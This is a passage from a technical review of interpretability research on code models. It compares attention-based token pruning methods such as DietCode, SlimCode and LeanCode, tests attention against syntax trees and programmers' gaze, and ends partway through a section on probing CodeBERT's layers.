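
### Attention averaged over a whole corpus

In *Diet Code Is Healthy*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recorded how much attention each token in more than 100,000 Java functions received from the other tokens. They used CodeBERT before fine-tuning and averaged the weights over all its layers and heads. They then averaged over every occurrence of the same token, so "file" has one score regardless of its role in a particular function.

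Among Java keywords, modifiers such as "public", "private" and "static" received the most attention, followed by "finally" and "return", while "if" and "switch" received little. Zhang and colleagues also sorted statements into 21 types. Method signatures, the opening lines that give a method's name and parameters, had the highest average attention (0.0041) and "case" statements the lowest (0.0023). Return statements scored high and loops low. The formula for statements passes the token scores through a softmax to make unimportant tokens count less. But these scores all lie between 0.00005 and 0.029, so the softmax weights differ by at most 3%, and a statement's score is effectively the plain average of its tokens' scores.

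Their pruning method, DietCode, uses these averages in two phases. The first phase gives each statement a value based on its length and the average attention for its type. It then solves a knapsack problem, selecting the set of statements with the highest total value whose combined token count fits within a limit. The limit is the target length plus the length of the longest statement, which leaves some tokens to trim. The second phase repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring token from the lowest-scoring statement until the code reaches the target length.

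Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with `readFile`, a method of 118 tokens that opens a file and returns its text. The target is 60 tokens and the longest statement has 18, so the first phase can keep up to 78. It keeps 77, dropping the line that creates the array `chars`, the line that prints errors and a final check that closes the file. The second phase removes 17 more, including `String content = null;` and the `catch` clause. The result still starts with `public String readFile(String filename)` and ends with `return content;`, but it uses `chars` and `content` without declaring them, so it would not compile. This may matter little for search and summarization, because the method's name already describes most of what the method does.

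To test DietCode, Zhang and colleagues lowered the input limit to 60% of its usual length, from 200 tokens to 120 for search and from 256 to 150 for summarization. They compared it with dropping tokens at random and with frequency filtering, which keeps the most common tokens.

| Task and model | Full code | Attention | Random | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java search, CodeBERT | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
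| Java search, CodeT5 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Python search, CodeBERT | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Java summarization, CodeBERT | 18.95 | 17.29 | 15.63 | 16.13 |
| Java summarization, CodeT5 | 20.46 | 19.25 | 17.65 | 18.74 |
| Python summarization, CodeBERT | 19.04 | 17.08 | 16.04 | 16.55 |
| Python summarization, CodeT5 | 20.37 | 18.53 | 17.07 | 17.77 |

Pruning by attention did better than both alternatives in every case. Fine-tuning CodeBERT for Java search took 11 hours instead of 21. The advantage over random dropping was smaller in Python. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because Python has fewer brackets and similar tokens, which makes attention more even and pruning by attention closer to pruning at random. But they measured a wider spread of attention across statement types in Python than in Java, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

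It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the attention scores. When Zhang and colleagues used only the first phase on Java search, CodeBERT scored about 0.68, the same as with random dropping. As the code got shorter, deleting only the lowest-attention tokens did worse than selecting statements. On Java summarization, the first phase alone scored about 16.8, clearly better than random dropping.

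The study did not compare attention with a direct measure of reliance. The obvious candidate, SIVAND, splits a function into fragments and runs a model repeatedly to find the smallest part that is enough for a task. SIVAND took 104 minutes to process 50 Java functions, so the full test set of a million functions would have taken more than 30,000 hours.

### What each kind of token is worth

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) objected in *Natural Is the Best* that attention depends on a model's design and training data, while the importance of a code token should depend on the code. They ranked the 1,000 tokens with the most attention in CodeBERT and in CodeT5, and found a correlation of only 0.43 between the two rankings.

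This is a good reason not to reuse one model's attention scores for another. It is a weaker objection to using attention as evidence about a single model, because two models may rely on different tokens. But Wang, Li and colleagues found that removing whole categories of tokens from Java functions affected the two models in similar ways. The table shows the fall in score as a percentage of the score on full code.

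| Removed | Share of tokens in search data | Search, CodeBERT | Search, CodeT5 | Summarization, CodeBERT | Summarization, CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols (brackets, separators, operators) | 51.38% | 2.83% | 2.67% | 0.59% | 0.73% |
| Variables | 15.48% | 12.52% | 8.81% | 3.83% | 4.88% |
| Control structures | 11.90% | 3.77% | 2.54% | 0.05% | 0.54% |
| Method calls | 37.47% | 8.21% | 6.81% | 2.21% | 0.88% |
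| Method signatures | 15.96% | 12.65% | 9.21% | 14.64% | 18.94% |

In code search, removing variables reduces CodeBERT's performance about 15 times as much as removing symbols, relative to their share of the text. Signatures matter most for summarization, probably because programmers often use the same words in a method's name and in its comment.

The removal results partly agree with DietCode's attention scores. Method signatures receive the most attention, and removing them hurts performance most. Control structures receive little attention, and removing them has little effect on summarization. The clearest disagreement is over symbols. In a heatmap of `readFile`, Zhang and colleagues saw so much attention on "}" and ";" that they concluded CodeBERT needs them, perhaps because they mark the ends of blocks and statements. But CodeBERT's search score fell by less than 3% when it was trained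 and tested on code without any symbols.

A possible explanation comes from prose, where Kobayashi and colleagues found that much of BERT's attention to punctuation falls on short value vectors. None of the three code studies measured vector length, so this remains a guess. The removal results also can't confirm that the model relies on "public" as much as its high attention score suggests, because they group the whole signature, including the method's name, into one category. A modifier that appears in most methods is little help in distinguishing them.

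Wang, Li and colleagues used the removal results to build a pruning method called SlimCode. It assigns each token one of eight ranks according to its category, keeping signatures and variables longest and deleting symbols early. The ranking comes from experiments that removed tokens from the inputs of the same two models on the same two tasks, although the later LeanCode study describes the rules as human knowledge. Comparing DietCode with SlimCode therefore means comparing average attention with a coarse measure of the effect of removing tokens.

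SlimCode did better than DietCode at every removal level from 10% to 50%, with both models and on both tasks. At 50% removal, CodeBERT scored 0.719 in search with SlimCode and 0.651 with DietCode, compared with 0.743 for full code. In summarization, it scored 18.63 with SlimCode and 17.67 with DietCode, compared with 18.58 for full code. More than 95% of the tokens that SlimCode removed were symbols or tokens outside all the categories. About half of the tokens that DietCode removed were also symbols, but it removed many variables too.

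These percentages overstate how much code the methods removed. SlimCode shortens a function only if it exceeds the reduced input limit. At the 10% setting in search, the limit is 180 tokens, while the average function has about 113, so most functions lose nothing. Long functions can gain useful text, because deleting brackets near the top lets later code fit within the limit. This helps explain why some scores rose as the methods removed more.

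Wang, Li and colleagues also tested random removal, which deleted the stated percentage of every function. In code search with CodeBERT, random removal scored slightly higher than DietCode at 10% (0.706 versus 0.702) and 20% (0.694 versus 0.686), even though it probably deleted more text overall. DietCode scored higher in search at 30% and above, and in summarization at every level, but some of that lead may come from DietCode leaving short functions intact.

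Wang, Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4, without fine-tuning, by asking it whether the code and description matched in each of 400 pairs. Guessing would be right half the time, and GPT-4 was right for 85% of the pairs with full code. As the removal rate rose from 10% to 50%, its accuracy fell from 74% to 63% with random removal and from 65% to 56% with DietCode. Random removal also did better than DietCode at every removal rate in summarization. DietCode's scores came from a different model's attention, so these results don't test GPT-4's own attention. They show that average attention in a small code model can be a worse guide than random choice to which tokens a larger model needs.

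### Attention from the classification token and the decoder

*LEANCODE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which came from largely the same group as the previous study, argues instead that attention can guide pruning and that DietCode averaged the wrong weights. For search, where the prediction comes from the classification token, it uses that token's attention to the code. For summarization, it uses the decoder's attention to the code and takes the highest weight each code token receives while the model writes the description. Both methods use only the last layer.

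They also object to giving a token one score everywhere. Words such as "accumulate" received high attention in signatures, method calls and return statements, but low attention in conditions. Their method, LeanCode, therefore averages attention separately for each type of statement:

$$\mu_t^c = \frac{1}{n_t^c}\sum_{\text{occurrences of } t \text{ in } c} s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the attention that token $t$ receives at one occurrence, and $n_t^c$ is the number of times it occurs in statements of type $c$. Suppose "buffer" occurs 10 times in signatures with an average score of 2.0 and 90 times in loop headers with an average of 0.1. Averaging over all 100 occurrences would give it a score of 0.29 everywhere, while LeanCode would use 2.0 in signatures and 0.1 in loop headers.

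When tokens are scored by attention from the classification token, those in signatures have an average score almost nine times as high as those in return statements, the next-highest type. In DietCode's analysis, even the highest and lowest types differed by a factor of less than two.

LeanCode then deletes the stated share of tokens from each function, starting with the lowest scores. These are the results for Java at 50% removal:

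| Task and model | Full code | DietCode | SlimCode | LeanCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, CodeBERT | 0.726 | 0.429 | 0.594 | 0.688 |
| Search, CodeT5 | 0.747 | 0.561 | 0.641 | 0.706 |
| Summarization, CodeBERT | 18.25 | 14.23 | 15.28 | 16.24 |
| Summarization, CodeT5 | 20.55 | 14.27 | 14.53 | 18.46 |

Wang, Ding and colleagues report LeanCode's largest gains for each task in their abstract. For search, these are 60% over DietCode and 16% over SlimCode, with CodeBERT. For summarization, they are 29% over DietCode and 27% over SlimCode, with CodeT5; the corresponding gains with CodeBERT were 14% and 6%. LeanCode's lead over SlimCode also depends on heavy pruning. In CodeBERT search, SlimCode scored slightly higher than LeanCode at 10% pruning (0.731 vs. 0.728) and 20% pruning (0.726 vs. 0.719).

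To separate the effect of the scores from that of the deletion procedure, Wang, Ding and colleagues used LeanCode's scores with DietCode's two-phase selection. At 50% removal, this raised CodeBERT's search result from 0.429 to 0.682, close to LeanCode's 0.688, so almost all of the gain came from the scores. The summarization results only partly support their other conclusion, that deleting individual tokens is much better than selecting statements first. LeanCode did better than the combination with CodeT5 (18.46 compared with 17.63) but worse with CodeBERT (16.24 compared with 16.73).

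The experiment doesn't separate the effects of LeanCode's four changes to the scores, so any of them could account for most of the improvement over DietCode. LeanCode takes attention from different positions, uses one layer instead of all of them, and averages within statement types. It also appears to collect its weights during fine-tuning, while DietCode's come from the pre-trained model.

It is somewhat surprising that last-layer attention works so well, because in Abnar and Zuidema's experiments on single texts, the last layer's raw weights from the classification token were a poor guide to the effect of replacing a word. Averaging over thousands of functions may remove much of the noise in individual weights. LeanCode never uses the attention weights for the function it is shortening, because computing them would take a full run of the model, and shortening the function afterward would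 save no time. Its results therefore support using average attention to rank tokens in their usual roles, but they aren't evidence for or against a heatmap of one function's attention weights.

### Retraining on pruned code or pruning at test time

Pruning the training data as well as the test data changes what a result shows about reliance. Zhang and colleagues pruned both, as did Wang, Li and colleagues. Wang, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned their models on whole functions and pruned only the test functions.

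A model fine-tuned on pruned code can adapt to what is left. If it does well, the remaining text is sufficient for the task, but the original model may still have used the missing tokens. For example, a model trained on ordinary Java might use "{" to find the end of a signature, while a model trained without brackets could learn to recognize signatures by their position at the start of the function. Removing "{" would then harm only the first model. Measuring reliance by removal therefore requires pruning the input at test time, without retraining the model.

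The same methods gave very different results in CodeBERT search under the two designs:

| Method and removal rate | Fine-tuned on pruned code (2024) | Pruned only at test time (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Full code | 0.743 | 0.726 |
| SlimCode, 10% | 0.740 | 0.731 |
| SlimCode, 50% | 0.719 | 0.594 |
| DietCode, 10% | 0.702 | 0.663 |
| DietCode, 50% | 0.651 | 0.429 |

Besides retraining, the columns differ because the 2024 experiments left many short functions whole. The symbol experiment avoids this problem because it removed all symbols, about half of the text, from every function. The retrained CodeBERT still scored 0.722. CodeBERT without retraining scored 0.594 at SlimCode's 50% setting, which also deletes mostly symbols.

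Symbols may therefore be unnecessary for the task and still matter to a model whose input has always included them. If so, the attention on "}" and ";" was less misleading than SlimCode's results suggested. LeanCode may do better than SlimCode partly because it keeps more of the code's familiar shape. In an example from Wang, Ding and colleagues at 30% removal, one version of LeanCode shortens `if (n == 0) return Y0(x);` to `() return Y0();`, which loses the condition but keeps the brackets and the semicolon. The researchers blame SlimCode's sharp decline on its eight ranks, which leave many tokens tied, but ties among the more important tokens should matter little while most deletions are still symbols.

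Pruning at test time has the weakness that Hase and colleagues described, because the model was not trained on pruned inputs. Some of the fall to 0.594 may have occurred because Java without punctuation is unlike the training data. None of the three studies reduced this problem by training a model on both the whole and the pruned version of each function.

A small drop at test time is easier to interpret than a large one. When LeanCode removed half of the tokens, CodeBERT's search score fell by only 5% despite the unfamiliar input, so on average the model's success depended little on those tokens as a group. This is the best evidence from the three studies that low attention, measured at the right place, identifies code a model can do without. It doesn't establish that the model relied on each token LeanCode kept. MRR and BLEU also measure how good the outputs are, not how much they change,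 so a model could write a different summary for every function and get the same BLEU score.

Wang, Ding and colleagues also didn't test random removal, so their tables can't show whether DietCode's 0.429 is better or worse than removing tokens at random. They repeated the GPT-4 test with GPT-4o, using code they had pruned with CodeT5's attention. At 50% removal, its accuracy was 77.6% with DietCode, 76.3% with SlimCode and 81.0% with LeanCode, compared with 82% for full code. With 400 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. DietCode did far better than it had with GPT-4 in the earlier study. The newer prompt stated that the code was incomplete, which may have helped, but the model was also different.

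Search and summarization depend heavily on names, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. *Token Sugar* (2025), which presents a reversible way to shorten code, argues that pruning methods like DietCode suit only tasks of this kind because they destroy information. When finding bugs, for example, the answer could depend on whether the code uses `<` or `<=`, and a method that deletes operators first would remove that information.

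### Larger code models

Code models are now much larger than CodeBERT, and many work as agents that read files, run commands and edit a project over many steps. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites AttnCompress, a method that uses attention to compress the histories of such agents. But several recent studies of pruning for larger models use signals other than attention.

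Results for general language models suggest that attention can still be useful on code. *Compactor* (2025) tests SnapKV, which keeps the stored tokens that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt. On code completion, Llama 3.1 scored 0.253 with its full memory, 0.256 with 10% of it and 0.223 with 5%. Qwen 2.5 scored 0.255 with its full memory and 0.288 with 10%. These models were not retrained for pruning, and SnapKV used their own attention on the text at hand, so this test comes closer to measuring reliance than DietCode's. However, the model had processed the whole prompt before SnapKV discarded anything, and completion depends mostly on the last lines, which SnapKV always keeps.

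Deleting individual tokens causes more trouble when a model has to work with the code afterwards. *SWE-Pruner* (2026), which prunes whole lines for coding agents, reports that 87.3% of its shortened code still had valid syntax, compared with 78.2% when lines were removed at random and 49.6% when tokens were removed at random.

*SWE-Pruner Pro* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which shares a senior author with DietCode, uses a model's hidden states instead of its attention weights to choose which lines to keep. The study tested two coding models, with 80 and 309 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled about 155,000 lines of command output as worth keeping or not, and a simple classifier then predicted these labels from the smaller coding model's last-layer hidden states. Given one line of each kind, the classifier would rank the line worth keeping higher 83% of the time.

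With a more elaborate classifier, the smaller model used 39% fewer tokens on questions about code projects, and its score rose from 7.60 to 7.84 out of 10. On a benchmark of 500 real bug reports, it fixed 335 bugs, down from 341. The larger model fixed 345, up from 326, but used 7% more input tokens. Wang, Shi and colleagues reason that because reading involves attention, the model must already encode which lines matter for its next action. Their classifier shows that the hidden states contain information about another model's judgement of relevance, but not that the coding model uses this information or that its attention weights would reveal it. None of the methods they compare ranks lines by attention.

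In *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use attention to find important tokens in code that a model is writing, rather than to prune its input. They studied four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They label a token critical if the model would have predicted it wrongly, if the model was very uncertain, or if later tokens give it a lot of attention. A classifier learns to recognize such tokens, and the system then looks up more of the project's code before continuing.

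Tokens with high attention overlapped little with the other two groups, so the models mostly attended to tokens that were easy for them to predict. When Duan and colleagues left attention out of the labels, the smallest model's success rate on one benchmark fell from 11.3% to 8.5%, but it was 10.4% when they switched off the classifier. Using labels without attention was therefore worse than using no classifier, so it is hard to say how much attention itself contributes.

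Removal experiments have also become more practical since SIVAND. *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution* (2026) repeatedly removes parts of a program to find the smallest part that still allows a successful bug fix, then trains a small model to predict which parts to keep. Like AT2, this approach runs the removals once and reuses the trained model. Across three large language models, it cut the number of tokens by 52% to 71% and raised the share of fixed bugs by 5.0% to 9.2%.

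*On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (2026) compares eight compression methods and also finds that shortened code can produce better results than the full context. As with the passages that AT2 discarded, the improvement means that the deleted text had influenced the original output.

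## Comparing attention with syntax and with human readers

The pruning studies tested attention by deleting code. Other researchers compare attention with something people already understand, such as the grammar of a programming language or the words that programmers look at. When the two agree, the researchers often conclude that the attention weights are meaningful.

### Tokens with the same parent

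A syntax tree divides code into nested units. In `for x in items`, the tokens `for` and `in` are both direct parts of the loop, so they have the same parent in the tree. Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, measured how often high attention weights connect such pairs in CodeBERT and in GraphCodeBERT, a similar model that also learned how data flows between variables. They gave each head the score

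$$p = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}(c) > 0.3]\; f(i,j)}{\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}(c) > 0.3]}$$

where $c$ is a piece of code, $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $f(i,j)$ is 1 if the two tokens have the same parent and aren't next to each other. If a head has 200 weights above 0.3 and 130 of them connect such tokens, it scores 65%.

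Wan and colleagues used 5,000 pieces of code, ignored attention to the classification and separator tokens, and left out heads with fewer than 100 weights above 0.3. The best head in CodeBERT, in layer 11, scored 67.25%, and the best in GraphCodeBERT, in layer 12, scored 59%. They concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax, especially in deeper layers.

A head could get a high score without responding to the code at all. In `max(a, b, c)`, the names, commas and brackets of the argument list all have the same parent. A head that always attended two tokens back would connect `c` to `b` and `b` to `a`, and both pairs would count as matches. To detect such heads, Wan and colleagues measured how much each head's weights vary between inputs:

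$$\frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} |\alpha_{ij}(c) - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}|}{2\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}(c)}$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_{ij}$ is the average weight between positions $i$ and $j over all inputs. A head with the same weights for every input scores 0. If a position gives all its weight to one position in half of the inputs and to another in the other half, the score is 0.5. One head in layer 5 that spread its attention almost evenly scored 0.25, while the best-aligned head in layer 11 depended much more on the content.

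This check rules out a fixed pattern, but the attention of a head that attends to the nearest comma would also vary with the code. Wan and colleagues don't report how often random pairs of tokens at similar distances have the same parent. Without that figure, it is hard to judge a score of 67%, especially since it comes from the best of 144 heads.

In another experiment, which did include baselines, Wan and colleagues compared the attention weights of each pair of neighbouring tokens, split the code where the weights differed most, and repeated this within each part to build a tree. For Python, the best trees had an F1 score of 45.4 for CodeBERT and 51.3 for GraphCodeBERT, compared with 16.9 for random splits and 26.4 for always splitting off the first token. Attention weights therefore contain information about syntax. But the experiment did not remove any heads or tokens, so its results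 don't show that the models use this information.

### Syntax and value vectors

In *Naturalness of Attention*, Saad and Sharma (2023) repeated the comparison for CodeBERT using the norm-based measure of Kobayashi and colleagues, which includes the length of the vector that each weight multiplies. The table gives the score of the best head in each of several layers for 5,000 pieces of Python code.

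| Layer | Attention weights | Weights with vector length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

Including vector length improved the match in most layers and moved the best match to layer 2. Wan and colleagues had found the best match in the deeper layers and attributed it to those layers' ability to capture longer distances. That explanation is doubtful if a fuller measure of the same model's attention gives the best match near the input.

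The two columns may not be fully comparable. Attention weights sum to 1, so a token can give weights above 0.3 to at most three others. Saad and Sharma rescaled the norm-based values to lie between 0 and 1, which means many more of them could exceed the same threshold. Saad and Sharma also give two contradictory pairs of figures for layer 10.

Their averages for each type of token help answer a question the pruning studies left open. CodeBERT gave its highest average weights to the classification and separator tokens, but these contributed less than identifiers and symbols once vector length was included. Short vectors therefore seem to explain the attention to special tokens, as in BERT, but probably not the heavy attention to "}" and ";" reported in the DietCode paper.

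### Where programmers look

For *Thinking Like a Developer?*, Paltenghi and Pradel (2021) collected 1,508 records of human attention from 91 participants. Participants read the body of a Java method and then named the method. The code was blurred at first, and moving the mouse over tokens briefly revealed them, so the records show which tokens people chose to uncover.

Paltenghi and Pradel compared these records with a convolutional model and a transformer that did the same task. Both models had regular attention and copy attention, which lets a model copy a word from the code into the name. A talk by Pradel (2023) gives the rank correlations with human attention, for all methods and for those where the model's answer was fairly accurate (an F1 score of at least 0.5):

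| Model and type of attention | All methods | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Convolutional, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Paltenghi and Pradel take the higher correlations as support for copy attention. A better reason to trust copy weights as evidence of reliance is that a high copy weight directly raises the probability of writing that word, even if people look elsewhere.

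They also suggest that models should mimic people more closely, because agreement between the two was higher when answers were accurate. However, some methods may be easy to name. If one identifier reveals the method's name, people and models will both focus on it and both succeed.

Results for program repair show that a model can attend to roughly the same code as people and still fail. The 2023 study *Where to Look When Repairing Code?* found that the models SequenceR and Recoder had correlations of 0.35 and 0.44 with developers' attention, compared with 0.56 between developers. According to Pradel's talk, developers fixed the bug in 68 of 98 attempts. Only two of each model's 80 top-five patches were plausible.

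### Words in a task description

Kou, Chen and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, 2023) studied six language models that generate Python functions from descriptions. Two programmers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 descriptions, on average about 7 of 30 words. Kou and colleagues then scored the words for each model in up to 12 ways. Six of these summed attention weights over all heads in the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model processed the description or while it generated the code. Four others used gradients, one used SHAP, and one replaced each word with a word predicted by BERT and measured how much the resulting code changed.

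Kou and colleagues call all of these scores "attention", but the scores from replacing words are much closer to a test of reliance than the others. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the programmers' words and each model's top five. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Model | Tasks solved | Agreement, word replacement | Agreement, last-layer attention while writing |
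|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 0.04 | not available |
| CodeGen | 23.7% | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| InCoder | 15.2% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-J | 11.6% | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| PolyCoder | 5.6% | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| CodeParrot | 3.6% | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The model with the most human-like attention weights solved the fewest tasks, while GPT-4 solved the most despite agreeing least with people when measured by word replacement. Kou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may reason differently from people. It may also be better at inferring a replaced word from the rest of the description, in which case replacing one word at a time would miss some of what it relies on.

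Agreement also depended on how the attention weights were combined. For the top five words, averaged over the five open models, attention from all layers scored 0.00 during reading and 0.12 during writing, compared with 0.27 for word replacement. Sums over the reading phase are biased towards early words, as are the totals that H2O uses to discard tokens. When Kou and colleagues compared the top ten words instead, last-layer attention during writing did as well as word replacement (0.27 and 0.26). Their conclusion that attention weights agree least with people therefore depends on how many words they count.

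Kou and colleagues also examined 211 incorrect solutions and judged that the word replacement scores could explain 57 of them. In one case, the description specified an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but the model's code required at least one "b", and none of the words in "followed by zero or more" had a high score. In 25 of the 57 cases, however, the right word had a high score but the code did not reflect its meaning. For example, when the task was to compute the nth Bell number, "bell" had a high score, but CodeGen wrote a factorial function. Kou and colleagues did not check how often correct solutions also had low scores on essential words, which would help in interpreting the other 32 cases.

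*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, a 2024 study of code summarization, compared programmers' eye movements with SHAP scores and found no statistically significant relationship, though one may still exist. If the words that influence a model differ from those that people look at, a heatmap that matches people's gaze would be misleading.

### Training on gaze data

Some researchers try to increase the agreement through training. In *Beyond Self-learned Attention*, Gesi and Ahmed (2024) studied identifiers, method signatures and similar elements that earlier research had found important to human readers. They found that attention to these elements was higher when a model's prediction was correct. They then trained models to attend more to them, which improved performance by up to 3.25%.

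Work with eye-tracking data has produced larger but less consistent gains. In *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 15 developers to train CodeT5. Its BLEU score for summaries rose from 5.36 to 10.32, but its scores on a measure of code quality fell slightly for code completion (from 5.42 to 4.77) and code translation (from 15.18 to 14.94). They did a single training run on a tenth of the data, and even the improved BLEU score is far below the roughly 20 that CodeT5 reached in the pruning studies.

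A broader study from some of the same researchers, *EYEMULATOR* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used recordings of 27 programmers. For each type of token, such as loops or variable declarations, it estimates the chance that a programmer looks at it:

$$\frac{\text{fixations} + 1}{\text{tokens} + 2}$$

With 60 fixations on 98 tokens, the estimate is 0.61. Training then gives more weight to errors on types that people look at often and on rare types. Six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters improved in all 36 comparisons, which covered completion, translation and summarization with both small and large training sets.

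However, much of the gain may come from changing the weights in any way. Llama 3.2 1B's code-completion accuracy was 81.94% with ordinary training, 84.37% with random weights and 85.13% with the full method, so random weights gave about three-quarters of the improvement. Random weights did much worse in translation, where DeepSeek-Coder scored 52.44% with them and 65.66% with the full method. But DeepSeek-Coder scored 66.87% with ordinary training in the main results, so the runs in that test don't seem comparable with the main ones.

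The trained model's attention hardly changed. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, went from 8.62056 to 8.62055 in completion and from 5.94433 to 5.94471 in translation. *EYEMULATOR* changes which errors count most in training, which can improve a model without making it attend to the code as people do.

*EyeLayer* (2026) adds a layer trained on eye-tracking data to Llama and Qwen models. Summaries improved in all four models tested, with larger gains in the smaller ones.

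Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, trained a model's attention weights directly. The model has about 350 million parameters and receives code and the words that a programmer looked at. The training loss is lower when the last layer's attention to these words matches the share of time the programmer spent on each. Su and McMillan tested the model on programmers whose recordings they had left out of training. The table shows the correlation with human attention for three datasets.

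| Task | Model and people | One person and the others |
|---|---|---|
| Describing Java code within a project | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Describing single Java methods | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Finding bugs in C | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The model sometimes matched the group better than an individual did, because individual recordings are noisy and the model learned what people have in common. The low agreement between people also limits any comparison with "human attention", since two programmers who both understand a function may spend their time on different words.

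Rewarding a model for human-like attention during training is useful for predicting where programmers look, but finding such attention afterwards is no evidence that the model relies on the same words. Pruthi and colleagues used a similar training penalty to hide a model's use of pronouns.

A higher task score shows that the training helped, and a comparison with random weights can show whether the gaze data contributed. To find out whether the model now relies on the words that people look at, researchers would have to compare how much removing those words from its input affects it before and after the training. None of these studies reports such a test.

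### Whether the maps help users

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether heatmaps help people understand a model, assuming the maps are faithful. They recruited 180 people with no background in machine learning and randomly assigned them to nine groups. All nine groups saw images of birds with predictions from the classifier VGG-16. Five groups also saw heatmaps, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation.

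Participants then predicted which images the classifier would get right. Akula and Zhu measured the percentage of correctly classified images that a participant expected the classifier to get right, and the percentage of misclassified images that the participant expected it to get wrong. Their measure of reliance, here meaning a person's reliance on the model, is proportional to the sum of the two. It does not reward blind trust, because someone who expects the model to be right every time scores 100% on the first percentage and zero on the second.

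The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. Two other kinds of explanation led to significantly better judgements, one showing how much a concept such as stripes mattered and the other showing what change to an image would change the prediction. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. Heatmaps also didn't help people tell which of three classifiers was most reliable. In a further test over several sessions, people's judgements improved less with heatmaps than without explanations, but only eight people took part.

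The title is overstated, because VGG-16 is a convolutional network and all the maps come from LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and three related methods, not from attention weights. The results are therefore as much evidence against showing untrained users saliency heatmaps as against showing them attention weights. They don't show whether attention weights are faithful.

Kou and colleagues asked 22 students to rate highlighted task descriptions from 1 to 7. The students gave SHAP 5.13, a gradient method 4.59 and attention weights 3.62 for agreement with their own attention. Yet for the same model, the gradient method's top ten words had matched the programmers' markings better than SHAP's (alpha of 0.31 versus 0.17), so even two measures of plausibility can disagree. The students preferred SHAP overall, but Kou and colleagues did not test whether it helped the students predict the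 model's errors.

### From agreement to reliance

Comparing a heatmap with syntax or with human readers does not establish whether the model relies on the highlighted tokens. If CodeBERT relies on brackets, as the pruning studies suggest it may, a faithful heatmap would highlight them even though programmers tend to skim them. Consistent with this, Basu and Chakraborty found that faithfulness had almost no correlation with human annotations.

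Agreement can still suggest what to test. Suppose a model summarizes a method called `sortByDate` as "Sorts events by date", and both its attention and programmers' gaze concentrate on the name. A researcher could rename the method `process`. If the summary stays the same, the model may have used a call to `getDate` in the body, so the researcher would then rename both. If the summary then loses the date, the model relied on the two names, although neither was necessary alone.

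Disagreement between attention and human readers can also suggest tests. Paltenghi and Pradel found that their models mostly ignored text strings that developers considered important. Changing those strings would show whether they affect the output. A researcher could also remove the head in layer 11 of CodeBERT that best aligns with syntax and check whether the model makes more errors on deeply nested code.

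*TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes a program that makes such tests easier. It shows how much attention each generated token receives from later ones, grouped by expression, statement or larger unit. A user can replace a token, for example changing `return` to `print` in a sorting function, and let the model continue from there. The attention weights help the user choose which token to replace, and the new continuation shows whether the change matters.

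In some applications, agreement with people is the goal. *Follow-up Attention* (2022) uses the attention weights of code models to predict which line a developer will look at next. The predictions were right 47% of the time when tested against eye-tracking data from 25 developers, compared with 42.3% for the baseline. A code editor could use such predictions to suggest where to look, even if the model relies on different lines.

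## What probes find in the layers of code models

Attention weights describe how information moves between positions in a model. Researchers train probes to find out what information a position contains. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a hidden state. A model may not use the information that a probe can detect, just as it may not rely on the tokens that receive high attention weights.

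### A probe for nesting depth

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether CodeBERT's hidden states contain the nesting depth of a Java method, or how many blocks of code lie inside one another at its deepest point. Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, tested this using the deepest level of indentation as a stand-in. They collected 10,000 methods, 2,000 for each of five depths. For layer 5, the procedure is as follows:

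1. Freeze the model, so that its parameters stay the same throughout.
2. Run each method through the model and save the classification token's hidden state after layer 5, a vector $h$ of 768 numbers.
3. Train a linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, to predict the depth from $h$, using 6,000 of the methods.
4. Measure its accuracy on 2,000 methods that played no part in training or in choosing settings.

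The researcher then repeats this for every other layer. The classifier is kept simple because a large network might compute the depth itself from a record of the tokens. A linear classifier can only add up weighted coordinates, so it succeeds only if the depth is easy to read from the hidden state.

CodeBERT's best layer reached 64.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. But BERT, which was trained on English text, reached 59.5%, so training on code accounts for only about five points.

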